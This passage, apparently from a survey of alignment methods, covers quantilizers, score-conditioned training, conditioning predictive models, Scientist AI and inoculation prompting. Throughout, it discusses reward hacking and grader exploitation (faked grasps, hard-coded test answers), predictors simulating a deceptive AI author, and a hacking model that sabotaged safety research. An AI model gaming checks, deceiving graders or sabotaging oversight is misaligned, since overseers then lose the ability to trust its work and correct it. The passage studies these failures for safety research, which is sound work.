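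The same supporters concede that the method still exploits raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. It also tends to perform worse, since predicting texts of every quality is harder than producing good ones, although the results are often fairly competitive. They are less sure of its value for agents that act in the world, where variety matters less. They also expect developers to deal with the remaining problems by giving models feedback on how to generalise, which suits reward training better than a method designed to stay faithful to its data.

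Conditioning still has a modest advantage, because the developer sets the requested score directly and can compare it with the scores people usually get. The effect of $\beta$ is harder to predict because it depends on errors that nobody has found yet.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer aims for a good score instead of the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks the actions by score. It then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$, keeping the trusted distribution's relative probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches pure maximisation.

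Let $D(a)$ be the trusted probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. Actions below the cut-off get probability zero. Those above it get $D(a)/q$, because the selected actions had a total probability of $q$ and must now add up to 1. An action that straddles the cut-off gets somewhat less. So $Q(a)$ is never more than $D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

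$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the limit is 10 times for $q = 0.1$ and 100 times for $q = 0.01$. The bound covers harms that nobody has listed, which is its main attraction for a designer who can't write down everything that matters.

In the example, a quantilizer gives the trick answer 2 percent of the time with $q = 0.5$, 10 percent with $q = 0.1$, and 100 percent with $q = 0.01$. Each rate is exactly $1/q$ times the base rate, so no tighter general bound is possible.

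*When to use quantilization* explains why Taylor considered the method optimal. A policy that makes any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the trusted distribution does could break the bound, because all the harm might lie in that action. Among policies that stay within this limit for every action, a quantilizer achieves the highest average score because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

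*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed its score. Without that limit, imitating the trusted distribution is the only policy with a guarantee. The distribution might look harmless on average only because a few actions do enormous good that the score doesn't record, and a quantilizer could discard those actions while keeping the harmful ones.

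Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with flawed or incomplete rewards, using between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people playing. Agents trained on reward in the ordinary way gamed the specification in all three. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward and fell over instead of hopping. The quantilizers achieved better true scores than reward training in every game, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a version of pinball, was the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over maximising, but don't show that it is better than copying people.

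MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions. An agent that makes ten decisions, each with $q = 0.1$, could make a particular sequence of actions up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but they are much harder to sample and score.

### Choosing q, and the price of more capability

One proposal is to set $q$ according to how accurate the score is. Developers would estimate the score's average error on ordinary behaviour, using examples kept out of training. By the same argument as for harm, a quantilizer can multiply that error by at most $1/q$. Developers would then choose the $q$ with the highest guaranteed true value, which is the average score minus the largest possible error.

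If the sound and poor answers are worth exactly their scores and the trick is worth nothing, the average error under the base model is 0.01.

| q | Average score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The best choice is 0.51, which is the same as accepting any score of at least 0.8. If developers could show that the average error was at most 0.001, the best choice would be 0.01, because even the top answer would then be worth at least 0.9. The full proposal uses a more detailed measure of uncertainty, and its best policy also avoids the highest scores when they are too unreliable.

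The proposal quantifies a vague worry about the grader, but developers need examples with known true values to calculate the number. These examples need to cover only ordinary behaviour, which is easier than judging every strange action an optimiser might find, though someone still has to decide how valuable good behaviour is. The proposal's supporters also admit that developers will be tempted to lower $q$ further whenever they want better performance.

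That temptation leads to the main objection, set out in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Suppose a task needs a plan so good that the trusted distribution produces one only once in a million attempts. The developer then needs a $q$ of about one in a million, and the bound allows a million times the usual harm. If one in a billion plans from the trusted distribution is catastrophic, the upper limit on the risk of catastrophe rises to one in a thousand. Finding such a good plan by sampling also takes about a million attempts, so a larger model might provide the same ability with less compute.

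One commenter on that essay replies that the aim is to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the trusted distribution, and thinks the bigger problem is that the trusted distribution may itself be unsafe. The obvious source for a trusted distribution is a model trained on human text. A prompt asking for the plan of a good and capable person could produce the plan of someone who only believes they are good. With a very small $q$, it might even produce the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a person.

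*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a related weakness in the KL penalty. If the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, the penalty no longer reliably controls a sufficiently advanced agent. If the base model were the person, an action the person would never take would have a prior probability of zero, and no reward could raise it. A predictor that is unsure about the person gives the same action a small probability, which a strong enough reward can multiply. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model with rewards and found signs that the theory is relevant in practice.

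## Training models on outcomes labelled with their scores

Suppose a robot tries to throw a ball four metres but it only goes three. The failed attempt still shows how to throw a ball three metres. A model can learn from thousands of such throws, good and bad, if each record includes the distance. Someone can then ask the model for a throw of four metres.

In this method, developers record behaviour of any quality and label each record with its outcome, such as a game score or a person's rating. They train a model to predict the recorded actions from the situation and the outcome. At run time, they put a good outcome in the input. Training uses the score as an input and does not optimise the model to increase it.

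If many records start from the same state, learning amounts to counting. Suppose 40 of them went on to score 10, and 30 of those 40 began with a left turn. A model asked for 10 should then turn left 75 percent of the time. In general,

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the recorded behaviour and $g$ is the requested score. This is Bayes' rule again, with the recorded behaviour as the prior.

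### From games to language models

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) gave the method its name because it predicts actions from reward, whereas many standard algorithms predict reward from actions. Any stretch of a recorded run can serve as a separate training example, so a single run of 1,000 steps provides about half a million examples.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) built a working version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent starts with random actions and trains on its best runs so far. It then sets a target score slightly above the average of those runs, and labels each new run with the score it actually achieved. The method comfortably beat standard algorithms on one of four tasks and was much slower on another. For one agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft, the target and actual scores had a correlation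 of about 0.98.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to fixed sets of records, using a transformer, the type of network behind language models. At each step, the model's input includes the score still to be earned. If someone asks for 100 and the first action earns 10, that input becomes 90. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the model averaged 74.7 points, compared with 63.9 for a leading algorithm that learns the value of each action. It roughly matched that algorithm on three of four Atari games, but on the fourth, Q*bert, it scored 15 and the algorithm scored 104.

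The method also needs fewer hand-written rewards. In one of Chen's tasks, an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches a door, and it is rewarded only at the door. After training on 10,000 random runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 percent of the time and the value-learning algorithm 13.3 percent. A designer could therefore leave out intermediate rewards like those that misled the Lego arm. But some of the recorded runs must succeed. About 3 percent of random runs reached the door with the key, whereas random movements almost never stacked the bricks.

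Much of the benefit of score labels seems to come from picking out good runs. On the robot tasks they compared, Chen and colleagues found that imitating only the best 10 percent of runs worked about as well as training with labels. On the key task, so did imitating only the successful runs. Labels helped more on Atari, where data was scarce and the model could also learn from poor runs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller network without a transformer matched the Decision Transformer on most robot tasks, so the labels probably matter more than the architecture.

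### Labels during pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled a language model's training text from the start of pretraining. They wanted models that avoided offensive text, did not reveal personal information, and wrote Python code in the recommended style. For each aim, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code in the training data. They compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the ratings.

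| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Discard documents with a low average score |
| Conditional training | Keep the text, with a marker for "bad" in front |
| Unlikelihood training | Train the model to make this text less likely |
| Reward-weighted regression | Keep the text but give it less weight |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, but weight the text by how far it beats a predicted score |

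In conditional training, developers mark training text as good or bad, then start each prompt to the finished model with the "good" marker. This reduced unwanted content up to tenfold, while the model did about as well as an ordinary one on standard tests of ability. Unlike filtering, conditional training lets the model learn language and facts from bad text without imitating it when asked for good text.

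Conditional training gave the best results on offensive text and Python style. On personal information, no other method was better at both avoiding unwanted text and staying close to GPT-3. The team used closeness to GPT-3 as its measure of general ability. Using labels throughout pretraining also reduced offensive text much more than adding them only during later fine-tuning.

The models had only 124 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones. The team also measured unwanted content with the same scorers that had produced the labels. A model that had learned to write offensive text that a scorer missed would therefore have appeared to improve.

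### Written feedback instead of a number

A correct but long-winded answer and a concise one full of typos might both score 0.8, so the score doesn't show how they differ. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) replaced numbers with short phrases, such as "very toxic" and "nontoxic". A language model has already learned roughly what these words mean, and on a summarising task, a model trained with words learned faster than one trained with arbitrary symbols for the same levels. After training on 19,000 prompts, the model trained with words wrote summaries about as good as those of a model trained on 116,000 prompts with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

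They also reported 62 percent less toxicity than PPO. But they took PPO's figure from earlier work, and Google's toxicity scorer had changed since then. When they rescored another method's output, its toxicity score fell from 0.196 to 0.148, so the change in the scorer may account for part of the gain over PPO. Training on longer, free-form comments produced summaries no better than the starting model's.

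Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, had more success with full comments. They used a base model with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, comment on its answers. In the first stage, they trained the model to produce each answer from the question and the comment. In the second stage, they put a favourable comment in the prompt, collected new answers, got a new comment on each and trained the model on the results.

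| Training | Average on five maths benchmarks | Average on three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Written feedback, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Written feedback, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

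The full method matched the best reward-trained model on each set of benchmarks, though its leads of 0.3 points are too small to show that it is better. GPT-5-nano also supplied the scores for reinforcement learning, so both methods had the same source of feedback. Reinforcement learning with an exact answer checker might have done better.

The model had learned to use the comments. On one maths benchmark, it answered 68.5 percent of the questions correctly when the prompt contained praise, and 17.1 percent when the prompt contained a comment that the answer was incoherent.

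Luo and colleagues argue that their method avoids reward hacking. They found that a model trained by reinforcement learning earned higher scores from GPT-5-nano without getting more answers right. This suggests that training on written feedback is less likely to teach a model to exploit its grader, but they did not test a grader with a known loophole. They also still used correctness checks to choose the first-stage examples, and scores to decide which comments were favourable.

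The method failed when the requested comments praised an answer for being concise. Short answers received that praise, training on them made later answers even shorter, and training became unstable. The team fixed this by removing every request that mentioned length. They still had to decide which kinds of praise were safe to request, much as a designer has to decide what to reward.

### Luck

Suppose a gamble scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always scores 5. If the recorded behaviour includes both, every record with a score of 10 comes from the gamble. A model asked for a score of 10 will therefore always gamble, although gambling scores only 1 on average. More data would not help, because the model has correctly learned which action comes before a score of 10.

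Asking for 5 would solve this problem, but sometimes no request works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between two actions that either win or lose. Suppose the good action wins 90 percent of the time but appears in only 10 percent of the records, and the bad action wins 10 percent of the time and appears in the other 90 percent. Wins from each action then make up 9 percent of all records. A model asked to win therefore picks the good action only half the time and wins 50 percent of its games, whereas always picking the good action would win 90 percent.

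They proved that the method works when luck plays little part and the requested score is common enough in the data. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If each step departs from its usual result with probability at most $\epsilon$, and at least a fraction $\alpha$ of records from each starting point achieve the requested score, then the average shortfall is at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

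For ten steps, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 1.2 points out of a possible 10. With no randomness the shortfall is zero.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that standard benchmarks hide the problem because, unlike driving or conversation, they contain little randomness. In their gambling task, a safe action always earned 1, but a model asked to score 1 still gambled about a third of the time and averaged about zero.

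They propose labelling each record with the average result of similar behaviour. A network sorts the records into groups, and training penalises any grouping that reveals how chance events turned out. In the first example, every gamble would get the label 1 and every safe action the label 5, so a request for 5 would produce the safe action. The method raised the average score in their gambling task to 1, the highest possible average, and improved results in Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048. Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as labels, but acknowledged that estimating them brings back much of traditional reinforcement learning.

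### Scores beyond the data

A developer who wants better behaviour than any in the training data has to ask for a higher score than any in the data. Chen and colleagues found that this sometimes worked, for example in the Atari game Seaquest. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* proposes trying this with language models, by training on rewards of up to 1 and then asking for 2, but leaves open whether the output would improve.

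Nothing in the training determines what a model should do when asked for a score higher than any in its training data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested requests for very high scores on a simulated walking robot. As the requested scores rose, a model trained on fairly good runs continued to perform well, but one trained on mostly poor runs quickly got worse. The method is therefore least reliable when the training data is mostly poor, which is when developers would gain the most from it.

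Even a score that is possible in principle may be too rare to learn from. Suppose one run reaches a bridge quickly and then gets lost, while another starts elsewhere, crosses the same bridge and finds the exit. An algorithm that learns how valuable it is to be at the bridge can combine the first half of one run with the second half of the other, which is called stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models trained on scores for whole runs cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls difficulty with stitching the central limitation of the Decision Transformer and covers several variants designed to address it.

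### Labels from a fooled rater

This method would also have trouble with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Suppose 18 percent of recorded attempts grasp the object, 2 percent fake it, and the rater approves both. A model that learns correctly from these labels will fake the grasp 10 percent of the time when asked for an approved attempt.

Training on written feedback can also favour answers that fool the grader. Luo and colleagues proved that the ideal version of their model is the best policy under a KL penalty when the reward is the logarithm of the probability of receiving the requested praise. An answer that always fools the grader into giving that praise therefore earns the highest possible reward.

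Chen and colleagues suggest that their method needs fewer safeguards than value learning because it never optimises a learned estimate, and so doesn't exploit that estimate's errors. This is an advantage when the data is fixed, because training does little to encourage tricks that aren't in the data. But the model is also largely limited to the abilities recorded there, and the usual way to go further is to let it generate new data.

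### Retraining on the model's own outputs

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* proposes a cautious way to train a model on scored outcomes. The model first learns from people's attempts at a task. It then makes its own attempts, adds them to its memory with their scores, and continues training on the mixture. Developers always ask for attempts that score at a fixed percentile of those in memory, such as the 95th, so the target rises as the model improves. This is a form of quantilizing, which Marks prefers to favouring higher scores without limit.

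The first stage has several claimed advantages. The model does not act while learning, so it cannot break anything by experimenting. Records of what people did also reflect preferences that the score leaves out. If nobody in the data knocks over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if doing so doesn't lower the score. Reward hacking and deception should be rare for the same reason.

Marks is less confident about the second stage but expects new behaviour to appear gradually enough for people to notice and penalise it. Developers could also slow the change by always keeping some of the original human records in memory.

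Marks also lists reasons for doubt:

- A model may act unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.
- It may represent human behaviour in a way that people find unintuitive, so that small changes lead somewhere unexpected.
- Bad behaviour may differ only slightly from good behaviour, and so appear suddenly.
- The method does little about a model that has learned a hidden aim of its own.

It also works only for tasks that people can already demonstrate safely, which may exclude managing a complex power grid.

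In the discussion below *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a commenter argues that one successful hack could change the model's behaviour immediately. In the commenter's example, a model that had been scoring near 100 and then earned 10,000 would raise its estimate of a high score and aim for the hack. Marks replies that the target comes from the recorded scores, not from the model's estimate of them. If the memory holds 10,000 episodes, the top 5 percent contains 500, and 499 of those did not use the hack. A model that always used the hack would predict those 499 very badly.

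Marks's reply makes an immediate switch unlikely, but the hack could still spread quickly. Suppose the hack always scores in the top 5 percent and the model reproduces that group exactly. The model then uses the hack in one attempt out of 500. Once it has refilled its memory with 10,000 new episodes, 20 of them contain the hack, which is 4 percent of the top group. After another 10,000, the hack makes up 80 percent of that group. Even if half the memory always consisted of honest human records, the hack would become about ten times as common with each refill of the other half. People would have to notice the hack while it was rare and recognise that its high score was undeserved.

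The commenter also points out that a model trained on text could be told about a hack, or work one out from related material in its training data, without having to discover it by acting.

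## Conditioning a model that only predicts

A base model can continue a chess game or a political speech without aiming for either side to win. Some researchers want to keep the most capable part of an AI system as purely a predictor like this, and to get useful work out of it by choosing what it predicts. To get good research, developers would describe a situation in which good research is the most likely text to come next, so they would not need to specify a reward for it.

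### Goal agnosticism

The pseudonymous researcher porby calls the property behind this proposal goal agnosticism. According to porby's *FAQ*, a goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. Any preference it has about the world has to come from a condition, such as a prompt.

Some dangerous machines would meet that requirement. porby gives the example of a machine that does nothing when a switch is in one position and as much harm as possible when it is in the other. The machine has no preferences until someone sets the switch, but it is plainly unsafe. So porby also requires that a random sample of the system's behaviour have a negligible chance of being a dangerous agent that resists correction. A broad language model could meet this requirement, because very few of the texts it might produce amount to such an agent.

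A model that only predicts can still produce output directed at a goal. If the prompt is a game between grandmasters, it will predict moves that aim at checkmate. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby distinguishes this from the model itself seeking a goal, which an ideal predictor would not do. Such a predictor would have no reason to resist being switched off or to disguise its internal workings, so researchers could search those workings for signs of a harmful plan.

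porby's argument that training produces this property starts with a model that predicts both chess and antichess, a game in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces leaked into ordinary chess, the model would predict those games badly, and training would weaken the preference there. It survives only where the input indicates antichess. As the training data includes more kinds of author, fewer preferences are common to all of them.

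Nearly all human authors share some preferences, such as wanting to stay alive, and these might remain in a model trained to predict human writing. porby would dilute them by adding computer programs, experimental records and other data that these preferences don't help predict. A model trained to predict only one person would not be goal agnostic, because that person's preferences would fit every input.

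### Dense and sparse training signals

The other half of porby's case is that next-token prediction closely constrains each output. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot earns 100 points for crossing a distant line and nothing before that. The reward doesn't specify how the robot gets there, so exploiting a simulator bug that launches it across the line earns as much as walking. A reward that compares every movement with recordings of people constrains how the robot moves much more tightly. Next-token prediction provides similarly dense feedback, because every token of the training text corrects the model's prediction at that point.

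This density discourages a model from sacrificing one prediction to make later ones easier. Suppose the next word is "cat" 60 percent of the time and "dog" 40 percent, and stories about cats are easier to predict. An honest forecast has an average error of

$$-(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.4\log 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

If the model instead gives "cat" 90 percent, its average error rises to 0.98. It gains nothing later, because the rest of the training text is already fixed. But if developers let the model write whole passages and rewarded the total number of correct predictions, steering the text towards cats could increase its reward.

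Frequent feedback is not enough by itself, as the CoastRunners boat showed. Training on prediction compares each output with an actual example, so the constraint on the model is only as good as the examples. The constraint also weakens on inputs unlike any in training, where porby expects output to become increasingly chaotic. A network that does a lot of internal computation between input and output would also have more opportunity to develop goals of its own.

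### Predicting useful human work

Evan Hubinger and colleagues worked out how people might use such a model in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, and users can condition only on what it would record. For example, users can stipulate that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is there. The image could be false because a thief could have put a screen in front of the lens.

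The main example in "Conditioning Predictive Models" is asking a model for research on how to make AI safe. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what such a paper would contain. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. The paper could not establish whether this was the best the model could do.

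Prompting a model for a paper dated 2050 might produce better ideas, but a model that has seen only past text may instead predict what a present-day author would write under a false date. Hubinger and colleagues suggest marking all training text with its true date and web address, so that a future date in the prompt looks like a genuine record. They have no firm view on whether predicting the future is a good idea, partly because the future may contain dangerous AI systems.

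### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger's team asked another version of GPT-3.5 for an article on the future of AI, and it ended the article with a line crediting "an AI writer", which the team considers very concerning. If the predicted author is a powerful AI with harmful aims, the output is the model's prediction of what that AI would write, possibly to manipulate the reader. This matters even if the model isn't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to trust a person doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence.

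Asking for better work makes an AI author likelier. In 1990 an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players, and by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose the model gives probability $p$ to a hidden superintelligence that would produce whatever text the user asks for, and humans would produce that text with probability $h$. The probability of an AI author is then

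$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)h}$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a text that humans would produce one time in a hundred has a 1 percent chance of coming from the AI, and a text that humans would produce one time in a million has a 99 percent chance.

Users could add conditions that make AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys the world's chip factories. But those conditions are improbable too, and they can't rule out an AI that already exists and is faking the evidence. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, though a superintelligence in the predicted world could persuade people to write what it wanted.

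Another option is to split a project into many short pieces of research that people could plausibly have done, and run them separately. Feeding one result into the next would defeat the purpose, since a year of research that appears overnight is itself suspicious. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting a malign AI, a thousand runs will produce one such prediction on average.

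The simplest precaution is to ask the model for less. Hubinger and colleagues propose making requests gradually more ambitious and stopping once the answers no longer improve, because asking for more would then add risk without adding ability. They estimate that the method could produce, at most, roughly what a group of very capable people could achieve in about five years under perfect conditions. They hope this would be enough to help align the more powerful systems that follow.

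### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose investors ask a model to predict a share price one year ahead and trade on the answer. If the model predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. If it had predicted a rise, that might also have come true, so accuracy doesn't determine which answer the model should give.

Historical text offers a model little guidance on predicting outcomes that its predictions affect, because its predictions never influenced that text. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might learn to choose whichever prediction is most certain to come true, and so make the world more predictable. They note that dead people are easier to predict than live ones, so this could lead the model to harm people.

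One remedy is to ask the model about a world where nobody reads its prediction. People could commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a particular result, and ask the model to predict what happens in that case. But other AI systems in that world might guess the model's output and act on the guess. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the condition probably has to exclude powerful AI altogether, which runs into the same limit as before.

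porby is less worried, because even a short prompt carries enough detail to narrow most predictions, and different prompts would lead to different self-fulfilling answers. A model would have to be strongly biased already to pick harmful ones consistently. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of deliberate steering. It doesn't help the investors, whose model has two accurate answers with very different consequences.

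### Whether training on human feedback leaves a predictor

All of this assumes that the model people use is still a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether that holds after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The resulting model may be the base model conditioned on something like "a helpful assistant wrote this", or it may be an agent that tries to get high reward. Choosing a safer condition might not stop such an agent from pursuing reward.

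The equivalence between KL-penalised training and conditioning supports the first possibility, but only if training gets close to the ideal policy. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this could fail. A base model needs some mechanism for planning in order to predict people who plan, and reward training might start using that mechanism to choose the model's own outputs. Or the desired condition might be so complicated that the network can more easily store a simple goal and the ability to work out what graders want. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reward training should help with the first problem, because the model would have to remain a general predictor.

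Even if the model is still a predictor, it may have learned the condition "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" instead of "this is a very helpful AI", since both could earn the same scores.

The evidence is mixed. porby notes that fine-tuning made GPT-4's stated probabilities less accurate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but says this might be a correct consequence of conditioning on what raters liked. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that o3 became more sensitive to graders during training, which is harder to reconcile with a harmless condition. Even if the late checkpoint was only predicting a character who pursues high scores, that character would be about as hard to control as an agent that pursued them itself.

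### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) objects to any model that predicts what people would say. Human authors have goals, including self-preservation, and some authors deceive. A model that imitates them may act on those goals in situations nobody anticipated. The paper proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, which would estimate whether a statement is true instead of predicting what somebody would say next.

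*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Most text enters the training data as a record that someone made a claim. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the data records that a company called its product safe on a certain date, and whether the product is safe is a separate question. The predictor answers such questions with probabilities, sometimes after a second model has proposed intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a requirement the team calls consequence-invariance.

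The predictor does not act on its own. Ordinary software around it can query it for the probability that an action will cause a specified harm, for example when another AI agent proposes to install a patch. The software compares the log-odds of harm if the agent installs the patch and if it does not, and blocks the installation if the difference exceeds a set threshold. If the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 with the patch and 1 in 10,000 without it, the difference is about 2.3.

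The main result of 2026 is a theorem that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes more than a chosen level of harm when this guardrail is in place. The theorem relies on assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that pattern. If a disaster required 20 underestimates, and each happened independently with a 1 in 10 chance, all 20 would occur together once in $10^{20}$ cases.

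Errors in a real network are rarely independent. For example, one error about a chemical could distort every estimate that involves it. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power from their guarantee, so it concerns hidden goals, not accuracy. They specify what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't yet provide a complete algorithm for it.

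Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. The case for Scientist AI is therefore still mostly theoretical.

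### Objections to relying on predictors

A predictor conditioned to act as an agent can have that agent's goals. porby agrees that nothing in the model prevents this, but argues that someone has to condition the predictor to act as a dangerous agent, whereas a system that maximises a badly specified reward goes wrong by default. Conditioning on strong chess also keeps the ordinary context of a chess game, so it shouldn't produce a player that would do anything to win. This is an advantage, but Hubinger's argument about AI authors shows that a user can introduce a dangerous agent by accident, just by asking for excellent work.

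A predictor could also cause harm through carelessness, for example by searching for a program to solve part of a problem and running one that is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an aligned agent would want to avoid this, but a predictor has no such preference. porby discusses a user who asks for a really good recipe and receives a script that launches a powerful AI agent. porby argues that a model able to write that script should also be able to recognise that the user didn't want it. That ability helps only if the condition leads the model to use it, for instance by describing an author who checks for side effects.

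Neither proposal prevents misuse. A person who wants a harmful prediction can ask for one, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave this out of their guarantee. Their guardrail could block the request, but not if the person controls the software around the predictor.

The best-supported objection is that predictors may perform worse than reward-trained agents on long tasks. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a predictor can plan by predicting people who plan. They admit a serious difficulty, since a model's best way to divide up a problem may differ from a person's. They also assumed in 2023 that pretraining supplied most of a model's abilities and used most of its computing power. Reward training has since used a growing share of the computing power, and its benefits seem hardest to replace on long tasks.

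porby argues that companies will avoid strong optimisers they can't aim, because an agent that pursues the wrong target is useless as well as dangerous. So far, reward hacking hasn't been costly enough to have that effect, and companies sell reward-trained agents that sometimes cheat. Predictors may have better prospects as a check on those agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Scientist AI could in principle guard any agent, however its developers built it. It would not have to outperform the agent in that role, but someone would still have to specify which harms it should look for and how much risk to accept.

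## Changing what the model is told during training

Developers who can't fix an imperfect reward or dataset can still change the prompts that go with it. Suppose many of the solutions in a coding model's training data hard-code the answer to a visible test. If the prompts are requests for working programs, the model learns to hard-code whenever someone asks for a working program. If developers rewrite the prompts as requests for hard-coding, the same solutions become examples of following instructions, and the model is less likely to hard-code when nobody asks for it.

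Inoculation prompting changes the prompts used during training, and developers go back to ordinary prompts after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it on four kinds of flawed data in *Inoculation Prompting*.

### Why asking for the hack can prevent it

A simplified case shows why this could work. Suppose a model picks between a hard-coded and an honest solution, and $p$ is its probability of hard-coding. Training on a hard-coded example raises the log-odds $z$ of hard-coding in proportion to

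$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p = 1-p$$

If $p$ is 0.02 under an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.98. If a request for hard-coding has already raised $p$ to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. Training then changes little, because the request already accounts for most of the behaviour.

Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on programming solutions that were all hard-coded. They then tested it on new problems, each with one visible test and two hidden ones. All four inoculation prompts led to more correct solutions and less hacking than training without them. With two of them, the model did better than it had before training, probably because the hacked examples still helped it learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on using the language C#, worked much worse.

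In another test, every restaurant review in the training data that mentioned ambiance had a high score, and the rest had low scores. Stating this false rule in the training prompt prevented most of the resulting loss in accuracy.

Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This fits the calculation, but Qwen 2 is an exception, because the prompts worked even though none of them made it hack before training. It probably learned to connect the request with hacking early in training, after which further training could strengthen hacking in response to the request instead of hacking in general.

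The team had expected the new instructions to work by making the hack an act of obedience. One member of the project, commenting on a post about the paper, now thinks the prompt instead makes the model behave worse than the behavior in its training data, so training doesn't strengthen a hacking persona. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. It replaced the prompt with a small set of added parameters, which can't give a model permission to do anything, and this still suppressed unwanted traits.

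Small changes in wording can have large effects. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently, found that prompts mentioning "malice" almost completely prevented wider misbehaviour, while prompts that mentioned only being "evil" prevented less of it.

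### Letting the model hack but containing the damage

Developers can also use inoculation prompting when they expect a model to hack and mainly want to stop the hacking from leading to other misconduct. Anthropic did this in the production-environment study described earlier, in which a model that learned to hack also tried to sabotage safety research. When the system prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked but did not become more broadly misaligned. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

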